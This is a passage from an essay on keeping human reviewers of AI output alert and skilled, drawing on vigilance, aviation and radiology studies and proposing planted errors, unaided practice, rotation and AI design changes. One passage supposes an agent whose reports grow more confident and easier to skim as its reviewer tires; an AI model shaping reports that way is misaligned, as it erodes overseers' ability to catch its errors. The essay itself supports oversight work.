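Planted errors can improve vigilance as well as measure it. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Making people wait before they answer has failed to eliminate this effect, which suggests that friction has to do more than slow people down. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and added trials that always contained a letter to find. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to 76%.

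The benefit was narrow, however. Students who were looking for both a T and an O, but only ever saw one of them in the planted trials, got no better at finding the other. A hospital that plants only large, obvious bleeds may therefore train its radiologists to find only that kind. An AI's typical mistakes also change with each new version, so the planted mistakes need to change too.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a less intrusive signal, which is reviews getting shorter while approval rates stay the same. They also propose two new and untested ideas, tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise and whether the agent's reports become more confident and easier to skim as the reviewer tires. They acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well. For example, a radiologist whose employer scores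 her on reading time can leave each scan open for longer.

### Practice without the machine

If skills fade through disuse, regular practice should preserve them. Much of the evidence comes from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with and without various automated systems.

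Most of the 16 pilots kept their hand-eye skills and could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, although only two ever practised with all the main aids switched off. Their thinking skills were worse. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, all but one made a significant error, and some lost track of where they were or what came next. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more of these errors.

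*Flying the Needles* (2016) found that hand-eye skills fade too. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precise manual approach to landing, and recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible because a pilot can become less precise without making the larger errors that Casner and colleagues counted. Neither study assigned practice at random, so pilots who practise more may differ in other ways.

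Practice doesn't always work. Casner and colleagues secretly introduced instrument failures, and pilots who said they had practised with puzzling readings in training handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that training may cover only a few familiar failures. This fits the finding about planted letters, and both suggest that reviewers need to practise on varied and unexpected errors.

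People also cannot reliably tell when they need practice. The Flight Safety Foundation describes tests in which airline pilots had not maintained their manual skills as well as they believed. This is a reason to test people's skills rather than ask them to rate their own.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, encourages manual flying practice but doesn't require it. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) advises airlines to include this practice in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. It also recommends that airlines choose the occasions according to workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience, and monitor flight data for any loss of precision. Some European airlines encourage pilots to switch off the automation whenever possible below a certain height, while others require full automation except at take-off and landing.

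In medicine, such practice is still mainly a proposal. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that clinicians do a minimum amount of work unaided. It notes that Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease is one of the few that regularly test the people who read their images.

The main risk of unaided practice is to patients. In the earlier example, the radiologist finds 85 of 100 haemorrhages alone and 92 with the AI. If she reads one scan in 20 unaided, the hospital will miss an extra 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35 haemorrhages per 100. It can avoid most of these extra misses by running the AI after she has recorded her reading, or by having her practise on old scans. The writer could draft a page a month without her assistant, which would also give her a dated sample of her own voice.

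### Rotation and time limits

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. Some evidence supports short turns. A 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, but detection fell faster as the shift went on.

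Nobody knows how long one person should review an agent's work before handing over to someone else. The work is more varied than screening bags but takes longer to understand. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to work out what an agent has been doing, she spends half of a 20-minute turn catching up. Changing reviewers at the end of a logical unit of work would probably be better. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would combine rest with practice.

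### What the AI can do

An AI's behaviour can support its user's judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is.

Asking for the person's view before giving advice belongs to the first group. A diagnostic tool could prompt the radiologist for her interpretation of a shadow before showing its own. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people learning to program had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received the AI's code, which kept them engaged and prevented passive copying. Experts under time pressure may be less patient with this than students.

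Stating uncertainty belongs to the second group. It should help, because people rely more on an AI that sounds confident, according to research cited in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). But it can also make people careless about the answers the AI presents as certain. As with software that ranks actions by risk, a reviewer who checks only the doubtful answers misses the confident mistakes. The AI should therefore state some of the planted errors with confidence.

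An AI could also withhold its answer on some cases so that the person practises. Mitchell and colleagues propose a milder version, in which the user decides whether and when to see the answer, but the people who most need practice may be the least likely to choose it. If withholding is compulsory, the AI should still answer at once in an emergency. The radiologist should also know the rule for withholding, or she may take the AI's silence to mean that the scan is clear.

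### Are these practices worth the trouble?

One objection to adding friction is that users dislike it, though they don't dislike every extra step. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, 98% of the clinicians who had to judge first enjoyed using the tool, and 95% would use it in their daily work.

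Employers may object to the lost time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy mentions research by Renee Gosline which found that well-placed friction improves results with little loss of efficiency, but it gives no figures. By the rule for when a review pays, using the earlier numbers (2% of actions are wrong and each correction saves 10,000), raising detection from 60% to 80% is worth 40 per action. A practice that achieved this would pay for itself even if it doubled the cost of a review from 20 to 40.

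A harder objection is that some skills aren't worth preserving once AI is reliably better. Practice takes time that people could spend on something else, and few would insist that accountants practice long division. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents will always fail sometimes, partly because people want them to be flexible. Their reply shows that somebody or something must be able to catch the failures, but not that every user must keep every skill.

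A better question is what the skill is for. If the radiologist needs it to take over when the AI breaks down, a second AI might be a better backup. If she needs it to find bleeds that the AI leaves unmarked, the hospital can test whether she finds them. If she catches very few of several hundred realistic planted misses, and practice doesn't help, keeping her in the loop would only make patients and managers feel safer than they are. The hospital should then stop describing her as the safeguard and find another one.

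The simulator test gives a good idea of which skills supervision itself needs. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Noticing a problem was not enough. A supervisor needs to be able to:

- say what the work is for and what would count as a good result
- predict where this particular AI is likely to fail
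- check a claim against a source that the AI did not supply
- work out what has gone wrong, and stop or correct it
- leave the AI alone when it is more likely to be right
- recognise when her own attention or standards have slipped

Supervising relies mostly on thinking skills, which *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* says tend to fade faster than physical ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose training people to read AI output sceptically and notice their own fatigue. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends periodically testing what surgeons can do without AI.

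For the radiologist, this means spending her practice time on difficult scans with no marks on them. She can probably let the AI measure the size of a bleed and lose the skill of doing it by hand, as long as she can still tell when a measurement is absurd.
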